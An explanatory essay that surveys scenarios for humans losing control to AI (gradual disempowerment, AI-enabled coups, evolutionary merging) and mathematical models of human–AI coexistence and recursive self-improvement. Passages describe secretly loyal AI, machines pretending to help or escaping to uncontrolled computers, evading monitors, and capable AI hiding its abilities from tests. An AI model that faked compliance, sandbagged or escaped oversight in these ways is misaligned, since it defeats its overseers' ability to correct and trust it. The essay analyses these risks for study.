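Hendrycks (2023), in *Survival of the Fittest*, a *Time* article, imagines a chief executive with a new AI assistant. At first it drafts emails. After some months without a mistake, the executive lets it manage the inbox, then spend the company's money, then plan whole marketing campaigns. Rivals that hold back fall behind. Eventually the AI runs the company, and the executive is in charge only in name.

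*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could gradually disempower humanity even if every AI system followed its instructions. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well mainly because they need people to function. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending, which mostly comes from those wages, makes up about 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even harmful ideologies have had a limit, since one that destroyed its believers would disappear with them.

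If AI can do all this work more cheaply, those protections weaken together. Companies that insist on human control lose to competitors that don't. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI, as some states rely on oil, and have less reason to listen to citizens. AI systems can sustain an ideology without any human believers. Repairing one institution may also damage another. For example, if the state pays everyone an income to replace lost wages, citizens depend on a state that doesn't need them.

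For a while people might be richer than ever but have less influence. Later they might be unable to afford land, energy or food because machines use the same resources more profitably, so a loss of influence could end in extinction. Early prosperity wouldn't be very reassuring, because in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

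The argument depends heavily on the claim that institutions serve people because they need those people, which is only partly true. Pensioners do no paid work, but politicians still seek their votes. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income, though it was already one before it found the oil. Laws and habits can evidently protect people whom the economy doesn't need, at least while most of their fellow citizens have jobs. Nobody knows whether they would still do so if almost no one had a job.

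People might also notice what was happening and stop it, perhaps with help from AI. If each person had a loyal and very capable AI adviser, it is hard to see why humanity would drift into poverty without noticing. Kulveit and colleagues answer that noticing isn't enough, because anyone who resists alone falls behind. That is convincing for a single company but less so for a large country, which can change the rules for every company at once. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while machines still needed people for a tenth of the work, people would keep some leverage.

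A handover of power to AI may be hard to notice because it would happen one task at a time. A ministry might ask AI to draft its rules, then to assess claims under them, then to advise the minister on changing them. Together these tasks make up most of the ministry's work, yet people who would refuse to surrender power to AI might never be asked to do so.

Enhanced humans might keep their jobs, and so their influence, longer than anyone else. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to stop investing in human skills once automation looks likely, presumably including expensive enhancements. And if institutions still needed a few thousand enhanced specialists, this would give them a reason to look after those specialists, but not everyone else.

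### A small group that takes over

Dictators have always needed soldiers to shoot and clerks to process arrests, and any of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what could happen if machines did those jobs. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that openly obeys one person. Someone inside an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to their successors, one of which could end up running part of an army. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

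A coup of this kind would leave a very small group of humans in charge. It would count as disempowerment if nobody could ever reverse it. Past dictatorships have ended partly because rulers lost the support of the people around them, but a ruler with obedient machines would no longer depend on that support.

People plotting a coup with AI would need it to reliably do what they want. If the AI had hidden goals of its own, they might carry out a coup on its behalf. So research on making AI obey its users could make coups easier, unless the AI also refuses orders to break the law.

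They would also need some advantage over everyone else. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), an analysis of podcast interviews, reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. This is a good reason to doubt that one laboratory could dominate the world for long, but it is less reassuring about coups, which may take only a few days. A president who already commands an army of obedient machines needs better AI than the opposition has, even if other countries have AI that is just as good.

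Working closely with AI is a form of enhancement, so a person with sole access to the best system would be the most enhanced human. Vinge's "sinister elite" could appear without implants or gene selection. Biological enhancement would take much longer to matter, but it could make such an elite hereditary.

### People as parts of something larger

Some supporters of merging people with AI want the two to need each other as cells and mitochondria do. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) uses the same comparison as a warning. Several times in evolution, organisms that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. In every known case, the parts lost much of their independence. When two ancient microbes joined to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other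 became the mitochondrion.

In Rainey's simplest example of how this could happen to people, every child must receive an AI system derived from the ones their parents used. Families then pass on a combination of person and machine. Because some combinations do better than others, natural selection begins to favour whatever helps the combination as a whole. If combinations do better when the AI makes the decisions, people gradually lose the ability to decide for themselves, and having invented AI "would confer no protection".

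Rainey had proposed the general idea with Michael Hochberg in 2025. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes an arrangement in which people might supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the information hub. *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual* (Santa Fe Institute, 2025) calls the people in this arrangement "subcomponents". Hochberg says the change would not necessarily be threatening, since earlier transitions produced more complex and stable forms of life. That may be so, but the whole can be stable without its parts having lives that people would want, as with mitochondria, which have been very successful by evolutionary standards.

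The family version of this scenario is too slow. A human generation takes about 25 years, and an AI system that a child inherited at birth would be badly out of date within a few years. Natural selection would need many generations, and by then something else would surely have determined whether people survive and keep control.

Rainey's other example, about businesses, avoids this problem because it does not depend on people having children. A company could store its routines, training and decision-making in AI, copy the AI to a new site and recruit new people there. Companies that copied themselves well would spread, and they would tend to keep the employees who complied with the AI. This process resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, except that the company still needs people. It weakens Butler's hope that machines will treat people well because they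 depend on them. Cells depend on mitochondria, which has kept mitochondria in existence but has not given them control over the cell.

People who merge with AI would be the first parts of such a unit, but they might not get the shared mind that Musk hopes for. Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a human–AI pair could gain some properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation before it counted as a single thinker.

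### Which of these need fast self-improvement?

Inherited flaws are the danger that depends most on speed. If each new generation of AI took five years to build, people would have time to examine each one, and a flaw would persist only if every examination missed it.

Competition between machines needs many generations of machines. Fast self-improvement would produce them quickly, and ordinary companies replacing their products would produce them more slowly. A coup would be much easier for a laboratory whose AI improved faster than anyone could follow, but a government with a mechanised army might manage one using AI that had stopped improving.

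Humans could gradually lose influence without any sudden jump in AI ability, and Kulveit and colleagues wrote their paper largely to make this point. Absorption into a larger unit might even happen more easily if AI changed slowly, since the partners would have time to adapt to each other. A ban on recursive self-improvement would therefore help a lot with inherited flaws but not much with the slow ways of losing control.

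### Critics of survival-risk stories

Some critics think the whole subject is a distraction. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, examined the assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found that most papers treat AI as a stand-alone agent whose abilities keep growing, and almost none discuss what AI depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. Many predict that machines will become conscious without explaining how. Others attach precise-looking probabilities to events nobody knows how to predict, which makes the predictions sound more scientific than they are.

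One exception in the review is the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that AI can improve itself explosively. He points to slowing hardware gains, falling research productivity and physical limits, and argues that such an extraordinary claim needs equally strong evidence. If he is right, people would have more time to catch inherited flaws, but most of the other dangers would remain.

Bareis and colleagues also argue that attention is limited, and that frightening stories about the future draw it away from the present problems of monopolies, dependence on privately owned infrastructure and the policing of vulnerable groups. AI companies also benefit from these stories, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. These are fair points about motives and priorities. But a company can have a selfish reason to say something true, and a review of academic papers can't show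 whether warnings about extinction reduce concern about present harms.

The criticism works much better against the story of a lone machine that wakes up and takes over the world than against the gradual loss of human influence, which is almost entirely about economics and politics. Bareis and colleagues ran their search in September 2024, a few months before Kulveit and colleagues published. Several of the present harms they list are also early steps towards disaster. For example, if a handful of companies own the infrastructure that everyone relies on, that is unfair today and would make a coup easier. People who worry about extinction or monopolies should therefore want some of the same laws.

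Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract arguments from the podcast interviews. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed mainly because of different forecasts and different beliefs about what causes what, rather than different values. LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agree that extinction would be unacceptable and about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

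The method has an obvious weakness, since about three-quarters of the conclusions in the interviews rested on at least one unstated premise that the language models had to fill in. Isolating the question of recovery is still useful, because people can study part of it before superhuman AI exists. A hospital or ministry that has handed a job to machines can try taking it back for a month to see what happens.

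## Mathematical models of people and machines living side by side

In 2026 several researchers used equations to examine Butler's hope that machines would treat people kindly for as long as the machines needed them. Their models use no data from real societies, so they are useful mainly for checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises and finding which premises matter most.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) works out when natural selection among machines would favour helping people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) works out what people could get from machines by bargaining. Both papers, which appeared in November 2026, conclude that dependence protects people only under conditions that could fail as machines improve.

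### Why selection might favour helpful machines

In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems belong to lineages. The copies in a lineage share the same training, infrastructure and weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how an AI system behaves. Each copy either uses some of its resources to help people, for example through public-health work, or uses everything it has to produce more copies. Helping people therefore slows a lineage's growth. It may also make people richer and better able to support AI, but every rival lineage gets that benefit even if it does nothing to help.

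Helpful machine lineages can still win because of disasters. A faulty update or a power failure can stop every copy in a lineage at once, and people then decide which copies to repair and restart. Helping people puts a lineage at a disadvantage in normal times, but if people prefer to restart the copies that helped them, it makes the lineage more likely to recover after a disaster.

The model needs only a few quantities:

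- *p* is the chance of a shock in one generation of AI, meaning one cycle of training and deployment.
- *c* is the cost of helping, as a share of a copy's resources.
- *s* is the accuracy of human targeting. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*.
- *r* = 2*s* − 1 is the advantage this gives to helpful copies. It is 0 if people choose at random and 1 if they never make a mistake.
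- *h*_H and *h*_A are the capacities of people and of the machines themselves to restore copies after a shock.

Suppose people judge perfectly, machines can't restore themselves, each generation has a 5% chance of a shock, and helping reduces growth by 10%. A lineage that never helps vanishes at the first shock, while one that always helps survives but grows slowly between shocks. After 100 generations with five shocks, a lineage in which half the copies help is about five times the size of one in which they all do.

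More generally, let a share *f* of a lineage's copies help. A shock multiplies the size of the lineage by (1 − *s*)*h*_H + *h*_A + *f r h*_H. A normal generation multiplies it by *m*(1 − *fc*), where *m* is the growth of a lineage that never helps. Because growth compounds, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

*p* log[(1 − *s*)*h*_H + *h*_A + *f r h*_H] + (1 − *p*) log[*m*(1 − *fc*)].

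The share of helpful copies that makes this as large as possible is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*_A/*h*_H)/*r*,

or 0 if the formula gives a negative number, and 1 if it gives more than 1. The term *p*/*c* is the value of the insurance, which is high when shocks are common and helping is cheap. From this the formula subtracts the help that unhelpful copies get by mistake, and then the machines' ability to look after themselves.

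With *p* = 0.05, *c* = 0.10 and *s* = 0.95, the insurance is worth 0.5 and human mistakes subtract about 0.05. The rest depends on how the two restoration capacities compare.

| Who can restore the machines | *h*_A/*h*_H | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|
| Only people | 0 | 0.45 |
| Machines have half the human capacity | 0.5 | 0 |
| People then double their capacity | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Machines double theirs too | 0.5 | 0 |

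With these figures, machines lose the incentive to be helpful once they reach about 42% of the human capacity. If people's judgements were less than about 74% accurate, selection would favour no helpfulness at all, even among machines that couldn't restore themselves.

### How machines could outgrow the incentive

Lo and Zhao also consider the case where the capacity for self-repair, which so far has required no resources, draws on the machines' own. With the figures above and *h*_H set to 1, each unit of resources that a lineage spends on helping yields *r h*_H/*c*, or 9, units of restoration after a shock. If better technology raises the return on self-repair from just under 9 to just over 9, the favoured share of helpful copies drops straight from 45% to zero. The lineage still spends about 4.5% of its resources on insurance against shocks, but none of that now goes to helping people.

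Machines could also lose the incentive to help people as their numbers grow. If people can do only so much repair work, ten times as many machines means a tenth as much help for each. A lineage whose own capacity was 5% of the human capacity per machine would then be at 50%, and its favoured share of helpful copies would fall from 39% to zero. Lo and Zhao prove that the share eventually stays at zero when machines can keep multiplying without human help. When they can't, shocks reduce their numbers, and in the simulation helpfulness then returns for a while.

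This argument depends on what kind of repair the machines need. A technician can replace only one power supply at a time, but a software fix works as well for a million copies as for one. Elsewhere in the paper, Lo and Zhao assume repairs of the software kind.

People might also stop choosing machines carefully, because finding out which ones were helpful takes effort, and everyone benefits from helpful machines whether or not they made that effort. In the model, careful people therefore have fewer descendants than careless ones, and careful choice dies out unless they keep enough of the benefit for themselves. Even then, it survives only if enough people practise it, because a few careful people can't make helping worthwhile for a machine.

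Taken literally, this is far too slow to matter, because a human generation lasts 25 to 30 years. But free-riding can spread without genetic inheritance. For example, a company that pays for thorough checks on its AI suppliers can lose customers to a cheaper rival that relies on other people's checks.

Faster self-improvement might also weaken the incentive to help, though Lo and Zhao don't pursue this. Suppose disasters strike about once every ten years and helping uses 10% of each generation's resources (*c* = 0.1). If a generation of AI lasts six months, *p* is 0.05 and the helpful share can't exceed *p*/*c*, or one-half. If self-improvement shortens a generation to one month and *c* stays the same, *p* falls below 0.01 and the limit falls to about 8%. Part of this drop may be an artefact. Lo and Zhao warn that the limit depends on what counts as a generation, and *c* might shrink as generations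 get shorter.

### Helpful, but not helpful enough

Selection could favour some helpfulness and people could still die out. Lo and Zhao describe the growth of the human population with a simple equation:

growth = *γ* + *Λ*[*fβ*₊ − (1 − *f*)*β*₋].

Here *γ* is how fast the population would grow without AI, *β*₊ is the good that helpful machines do, and *β*₋ is the harm that other machines do. *Λ* is the influence of machines on human life, which rises with the number of machines per person. If that influence can grow without limit, *γ* eventually stops mattering, and people survive only if the share of machines that are helpful is above *β*₋/(*β*₊ + *β*₋).

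If a helpful machine does as much good as an unhelpful one does harm, more than half of the machines have to help. In the earlier example, the favoured share was at most 45%, and it is about 34% when the machines' capacity for restoration is a tenth of people's. If those machines could also outgrow people unaided, the human population would shrink towards zero while a third of the machines were still helping.

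In this model, machines that can't restore themselves at all can't drive people extinct, provided the machines' influence has some upper limit. As people die, fewer machines recover from each shock, and the harm declines as the number of machines falls. Butler hoped for roughly this protection, but the human population can still fall a long way before it recovers.

When machines can restore themselves, the outcome may depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when the shocks came. In 52% of them, helpfulness passed the required level within ten human generations, and people flourished from then on. In one run, five early shocks saved the human population by holding back the machines while the population grew and added to its capacity for repair. In another run, a single early shock wasn't enough.

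Nobody knows realistic values for any of these quantities. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they chose for illustration, all with machines that couldn't restore themselves. Helpfulness reached the level needed for human survival in 2.4% of the combinations. When people could reward helpful machines in normal times as well as after shocks, a reward worth 20% of a copy's normal output raised that share to 36%.

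Lo and Zhao stress that the percentages are not chances of survival, but the size of the jump is a good reason to reward helpful machines before disasters happen. Selection favours complete helpfulness whenever *rB* is at least *c*, where *B* is the size of the reward. With the earlier accuracy and cost, a reward of about 11% would be enough.

These results depend on assumptions that the model can't test. It assumes that a machine always gives something up by helping, and that each copy decides independently whether to help. If all the copies in a lineage acted together, selection would favour either complete helpfulness or none. The model also leaves out engineers who deliberately design each successor, which Boudry and Friederich would consider a serious omission. Its machines never plan ahead, whereas a machine that understood the incentives could choose to help people only while it needed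 them.

### Punishing unhelpful machines

At present people can refuse to run or copy machines that behave badly, as well as choose which ones to repair. Lo and Zhao treat this refusal as a penalty on reproduction. In their model, a machine can respond by carrying on as before, really helping, pretending to help, or escaping to computers that people don't control. Selection favours whichever response leaves the most copies.

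In one example, a machine loses 10% of its copies by helping, 15% by pretending to help and 20% by escaping, while inspectors misjudge one machine in ten. Really helping is the best choice only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Machines do better to ignore a weaker penalty. Under a stronger one, they do better to pretend, because inspectors sometimes punish machines that really help. With a 90% penalty, a machine that really helps keeps 82% of its copies on average, while one that pretends keeps 85%. If inspectors misjudged only one machine in twenty, really helping would still be the best choice under the harshest penalty, though only just.

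Helpfulness that people impose may also fade once they lose control. Suppose helping reduces a machine's reproductive success by 5% per generation, AI goes through 50 generations for each human one, and people treat all machines alike. Within one human generation, the ratio of lineages that always help to those that never do would fall to about 8% of its starting value. The decline was much slower in simulations where people went on favouring helpful machines. The helpful share averaged at least 87% over the first human generation, although selection would eventually reduce it to between 20% and 48%. An inspection soon after people gave up control would therefore greatly overstate how helpful the machines would be in the long run.

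Control also requires people who can still manage without AI. Keeping up these skills puts people at a disadvantage and helps them only if AI fails. In the model, the share of people who keep them settles at the chance of an AI failure per human generation divided by the size of the disadvantage. With a 3% chance of failure and a 30% disadvantage, one person in ten stays independent. This share falls as AI becomes more reliable, so fewer people would be able to control it.

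Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, also finds that control can be too strong as well as too weak. The simulations track human well-being, AI development, governance and conflict, which all affect one another. A coexistence score of 0.99 under moderate governance fell to 0.32 with no governance and 0.35 with too much. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination and 7% to a state in which neither side gained much. AI domination mostly occurred when AI was already highly developed at the start. In the underlying theory, coexistence is stable if the forces that restrain the system, including governance, outweigh the strongest mutual reinforcement between people and machines.

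These numbers deserve little weight. Chakraborty chose the parameters for illustration and built governance into the equations as a stabilising force, so its stabilising effect in the results is expected. Chakraborty also proves that every starting point leads to the same outcome when the model's stability condition holds. The simulations led to three different outcomes, so they evidently don't meet that condition.

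### What people could get by bargaining

Mohseni treats people and machines as two parties who divide a fixed stock of resources. A deal normally leaves both sides better off than they would be without one. Suppose people's lives were worth 100 before AI and would be worth 60 if bargaining failed, because machines would outbid them for land and energy. People should then accept a deal worth 65, although even without any violence it leaves them much worse off than if nobody had built the machines.

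Let *x* be the share of resources that people get. Mohseni measures human welfare as 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* now stands for the productivity of resources in human hands rather than accuracy. Before AI, people had everything and *s* was 1. AI raises *s*, so people can live as well as before on a share of 1/*s*, which is a fifth if *s* is 5.

The machines work at full productivity only if people get at least a share *x̄*, which is what it takes to sustain human labour and institutions. Otherwise the machines produce only a fraction *θ* of what they could have made from the same resources. This fraction measures their independence, from 0 if they can do nothing without people to 1 if they don't need people at all. When the machines don't care about people, a deal that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only if

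*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, 1/*s*).

To see why, suppose machines could make 100 units with all the resources and full human co-operation, and 85 units alone. If *s* is 5, people need a fifth of the resources, so the machines would make 80 units by co-operating, fewer than they could make alone. If *s* is 10, people need a tenth, so the machines would make 90 units and both sides can gain. The limit on independence is therefore 0.8 at *s* = 5 and 0.9 at *s* = 10, provided that *x̄* is small enough. If human labour and institutions took 15% of the resources to sustain, the limit at *s* = 10 would be 0.85.

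The comparison depends on how much of the machines' output still requires people, not on how capable the machines are. If the machines become ten times as productive both with people and without them, the result is the same.

People may not get a good deal even when one is possible. Machines with nearly all the bargaining power would pay people just enough to keep them working or to stop them walking away, whichever was more. That could be less than people had before AI, even if the machines could produce nothing without them. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameters. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62% of them, but without any alignment the two sides reached one in only 37%. These shares, too, depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose.

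Even if machines needed nothing from people, people could still bargain for their old standard of living by threatening damage, if they could destroy more than 1/*s* of what the machines could produce (a tenth at *s* = 10). This would be deterrence rather than partnership, since the machines would be better off if people disappeared. The deterrent would weaken if the machines' output grew faster than people's power to damage it.

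### How much the machines would have to care

Once people have no leverage, they have to rely on alignment. Mohseni represents it as the weight that an AI gives to human welfare against its own goal, from 0 to 1. For fully independent machines this weight has to be at least

(*κ*/*s*) / (*κ*/*s* + 0.63),

where *κ* is how much the machines can achieve with all the resources and 0.63 is human welfare before AI. With *s* at 10, the minimum is 0.94 when *κ* is 100 and 0.994 when *κ* is 1,000. The exact numbers mean little because they depend on the units. The trend is more important. As machines become more capable, they give up more and more of what they want by leaving people their share, so they have to care about people almost to the exclusion of everything else.

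This result depends on the machines having goals they can never fully satisfy. If an AI's goals can be satisfied, moderate alignment is enough. The required alignment also stops rising if human productivity grows as fast as machine capability, because *κ*/*s* then stays the same. Mohseni doubts that productivity could keep pace for long, since people need some land, food and energy whatever the technology. An AI that needed nothing from people might also leave them alone, and Mohseni concedes that they would then lose nothing. But the AI would need to have no use for the land and energy people depend on.

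Aligned machines might not stay in the majority either. They leave people a share of resources, which misaligned machines keep and can use to multiply. Mohseni shows that misaligned machines spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share that aligned machines give up. Suppose aligned machines leave people 20%, and monitors catch 80% of misaligned machines and take 30% of the resources of each one they catch. The expected penalty is 24%, so misaligned machines die out. If monitors catch only half of them, the expected penalty is 15% and misaligned machines take over.

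Drawing the monitors from the same population of machines makes the problem worse, because there are fewer honest monitors as more machines become misaligned. In this example, aligned machines would recover if fewer than about 17% of the population were misaligned, and would otherwise lose.

Harsher penalties look safer here than in Lo and Zhao's model only because these machines cannot fake good behaviour. Mohseni considers deception separately. If people will halt any AI they know to be highly capable, every highly capable AI, including an aligned one, has a reason to hide its ability, so tests of ability stop working when people most need them.

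The weakest part of the argument is the premise that machines will need people less and less. Mohseni gives reasons for it, such as robots that could take over the supply chain for computing, but acknowledges it is an assumption. If the economy keeps producing new tasks for people, machines might still need them and the bargain could last.

### What enhancement would have to change

Neither model contains enhanced humans. The equations still suggest what enhancement would have to achieve, but this is an inference that neither paper makes.

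In Lo and Zhao's main model, better judgement alone wouldn't do much. With machines that can't restore themselves, raising people's accuracy from 95% to 100% would raise the favoured share of helpful machines from 45% to 50%. With machines that have half the human capacity for restoration, perfect accuracy would bring the share to less than 3%. Enhancement would also have to raise *h*_H, the human capacity for restoration, and keep raising it as fast as machines improved their own. A single improvement in human ability would help only temporarily. Better judgement would help more in inspecting and punishing machines, where cutting errors from one in ten to one in twenty makes even severe penalties work.

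Working closely with AI is a poor way to raise *h*_H, and also a poor way to prepare people to inspect AI for flaws. Engineers would lose the AI's help just when they had to repair the lineage that supplied it.

In Mohseni's model, enhancement would most obviously raise *s*. Doubling it from 5 to 10 raises the limit on machine independence by 0.1. Doubling it again adds at most 0.05, and no increase helps once machines are fully independent. Higher productivity would make people cheaper to look after, so smaller penalties would be enough to keep misaligned machines from spreading. Enhancement could also raise *x̄* by making people more expensive, if they needed costly implants and long training.

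Enhancement would do more good if it gave people abilities that machines continued to need, which would keep *θ* lower. Who benefited would then depend on how many people had those abilities. Mohseni shows that if several interchangeable groups can supply what machines need, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would if bargaining failed. A small group with something irreplaceable does much better. In a computed example, an elite of 5% controls a vital input such as computing and stays better off than before AI until machines are 92% independent, even if the machines don't care about anyone. Everyone else needs highly aligned machines at much lower levels of independence, partly because the example assumes they have less bargaining power and more to lose.

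Rare enhanced specialists could end up in the same position as that elite. If enhancement were common, its benefits would be spread more fairly, but enhanced people would have little leverage unless they bargained together.

### Law, property and usefulness

Some writers think people could be safe without keeping up with machines or relying on their kindness. In a 2009 post quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees need the locals to respect their property, but not to share their values or want their labour. Hanson thought people could live comfortably on what they owned if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people.

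This idea is attractive because robots might uphold property law for their own benefit, and so be reluctant to set a precedent by robbing people. But societies have often protected property among insiders while taking it from outsiders, as European settlers did in the Americas. Mohseni adds that someone has to enforce the law after people have lost their leverage. If the enforcer is another AI, people again depend on its alignment.

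Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using law earlier, while each side still has something to offer. They argue that current law worsens the conflict between companies and AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. A company will want to switch off or retrain such a system, and the system can pursue its goals only if it resists, so each side does best by disabling the other. In their view, a right not to be switched off wouldn't help much, because people couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting it. They would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People could then trade computing power for a cancer cure, for example, and after many such trades each side would have a lot to lose from a war.

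Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets 3 points from peace, 4 from a successful surprise attack, 0 from suffering one, and 1 from open conflict. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade adds 5 points to the value of peace, each side does better by keeping the peace as long as it expects the other to do the same. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it.

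Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights are not a complete solution, and Mohseni notes that they set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from people. The rights could also shorten the period in which they work, because an AI that can own property can buy its own computers, backups and repairs, and so become more independent.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argued that people might stay useful even if AI became better than them at everything. Suppose an hour's medical appointment is worth $1,000 if an AI does it and $200 if a human doctor does. If the same computing power could earn $2,000 on electrical engineering, it makes sense to use the AI for engineering and let the human doctor see the patient. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it holds however good the AI is, as long as there isn't enough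 computing power for everything.

People can have a comparative advantage and still be poor. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, points out that no economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone, or wages that people can live on. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a LessWrong post, adds that most of the gains could go to the owners of capital. Mohseni's condition illustrates the problem. If human co-operation accounted for 3% of what machines produced, the machines would gain something by trading with people, but people who needed a tenth of all resources to live as well as before could not earn that much.

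Smith had made an exception for resources that people and AI both need, and in a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* he put it first. Comparative advantage protects people when the scarce resource is one that only AI uses, such as chips, but not when AI competes with them for energy and land. Horses could still pull things after the car arrived, but their owners had better uses for the stables. Smith therefore favours legal limits on how much energy and land data centres can take. Such limits could protect people even if their wages collapsed, as long as governments still answered to voters who no longer had much economic power.

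## How fast machines are improving machines

How long people keep any bargaining power over machines depends on how fast the machines improve. AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI, so each improvement could speed up the next, but only if their contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder.

### A model of the feedback

Let *A* be how capable AI is and *R* the amount of research effort that goes into improving it. A common model in the economics of research is

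growth rate of *A* = *A*^(−*β*) × *R*^*λ*.

The exponent *β* measures how quickly discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones, and *λ* measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery. If *λ* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace.

Now suppose machines do all the research, and machines that are twice as capable supply twice the effort. *R* then rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate becomes *A*^(*λ* − *β*), and progress speeds up only if *λ* is greater than *β*. Here is what happens if *β* is 1 and the first doubling of capability takes a year:

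| *λ* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 87% | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 100% | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 115% | 42 months | 20 years |

If *λ* is 1.2, the time capability takes to double shrinks so quickly that capability would become infinite in under eight years, so some limit outside the equation would have to stop it. If *λ* is 0.8, progress slows down even though machines still do all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that machines able to design better machines might not cause an intelligence explosion if good ideas became scarce fast enough, whereas Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

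Cunningham and colleagues estimate the ratio of *λ* to *β* from history by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithms become more efficient when they need less computing power to produce an equally capable model. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which puts the ratio at about 1, on the borderline. They also list other estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency, ranging from 1.5-fold to 10-fold. With the same growth in effort, those would put the ratio between 0.4 and 2.1. We therefore can't tell from the history of AI research whether full automation would make progress speed up or slow down.

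### Computing power, experiments and data

Machines can't supply everything that AI research needs, because testing ideas takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models.

If research effort depends equally on thinking and experiments, and better machines multiply only the thinking, then only half of *λ* counts toward the feedback. With *λ* at 1.2 and *β* at 1, each doubling would take 32% longer than the last instead of 13% less time, and *λ* would have to exceed 2 before progress sped up. This assumes that better thinking can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can't, progress will go at the speed of the experiments.

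*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far thinking can replace computing power. Two ways of fitting the data gave opposite answers. It is hard to tell which is right, partly because nobody outside the laboratories knows whether experiments have to get bigger as the models do.

AI might also speed up research only for a while. If half the cost of training a model comes from a process that AI can't optimise, AI can at most halve the total cost. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can run at most twice as fast on that chip. And if better models depend on better data, faster algorithms won't help much unless AI can produce the data too.

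These limits are all plausible, but nobody has shown that any of them will take effect soon. Two researchers who co-wrote the economics paper work at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. In a July 2026 note, they found the evidence for each limit less than overwhelming and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration" (METR, 2026).

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated how strong the feedback is now. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. They estimate that each extra unit on the index must raise research productivity by about 15% for the acceleration to be self-sustaining, which means it would continue even if laboratories stopped adding staff and computers. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two successive Anthropic models, are one unit apart.

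Anthropic's models gained 16 units between February 2025 and Opus 4.8. If AI made the company's researchers four times as productive over that period, as they reported in a survey, each unit raised their productivity by about 9% on average. This is well below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is too high. But they also think the return per unit is rising, so an average over the whole period could understate the recent return.

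### What Anthropic measured

Much of the public evidence on how AI speeds up AI research comes from an essay Anthropic published in June 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. The figure comes from attributing merged lines to their authors. Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's lines, and other software generated some of the rest, so people probably typed less than 20% of the code.

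The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. People also write things they wouldn't have bothered with before, because code is easier to produce. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, so without Claude it presumably wouldn't have been done.

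In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

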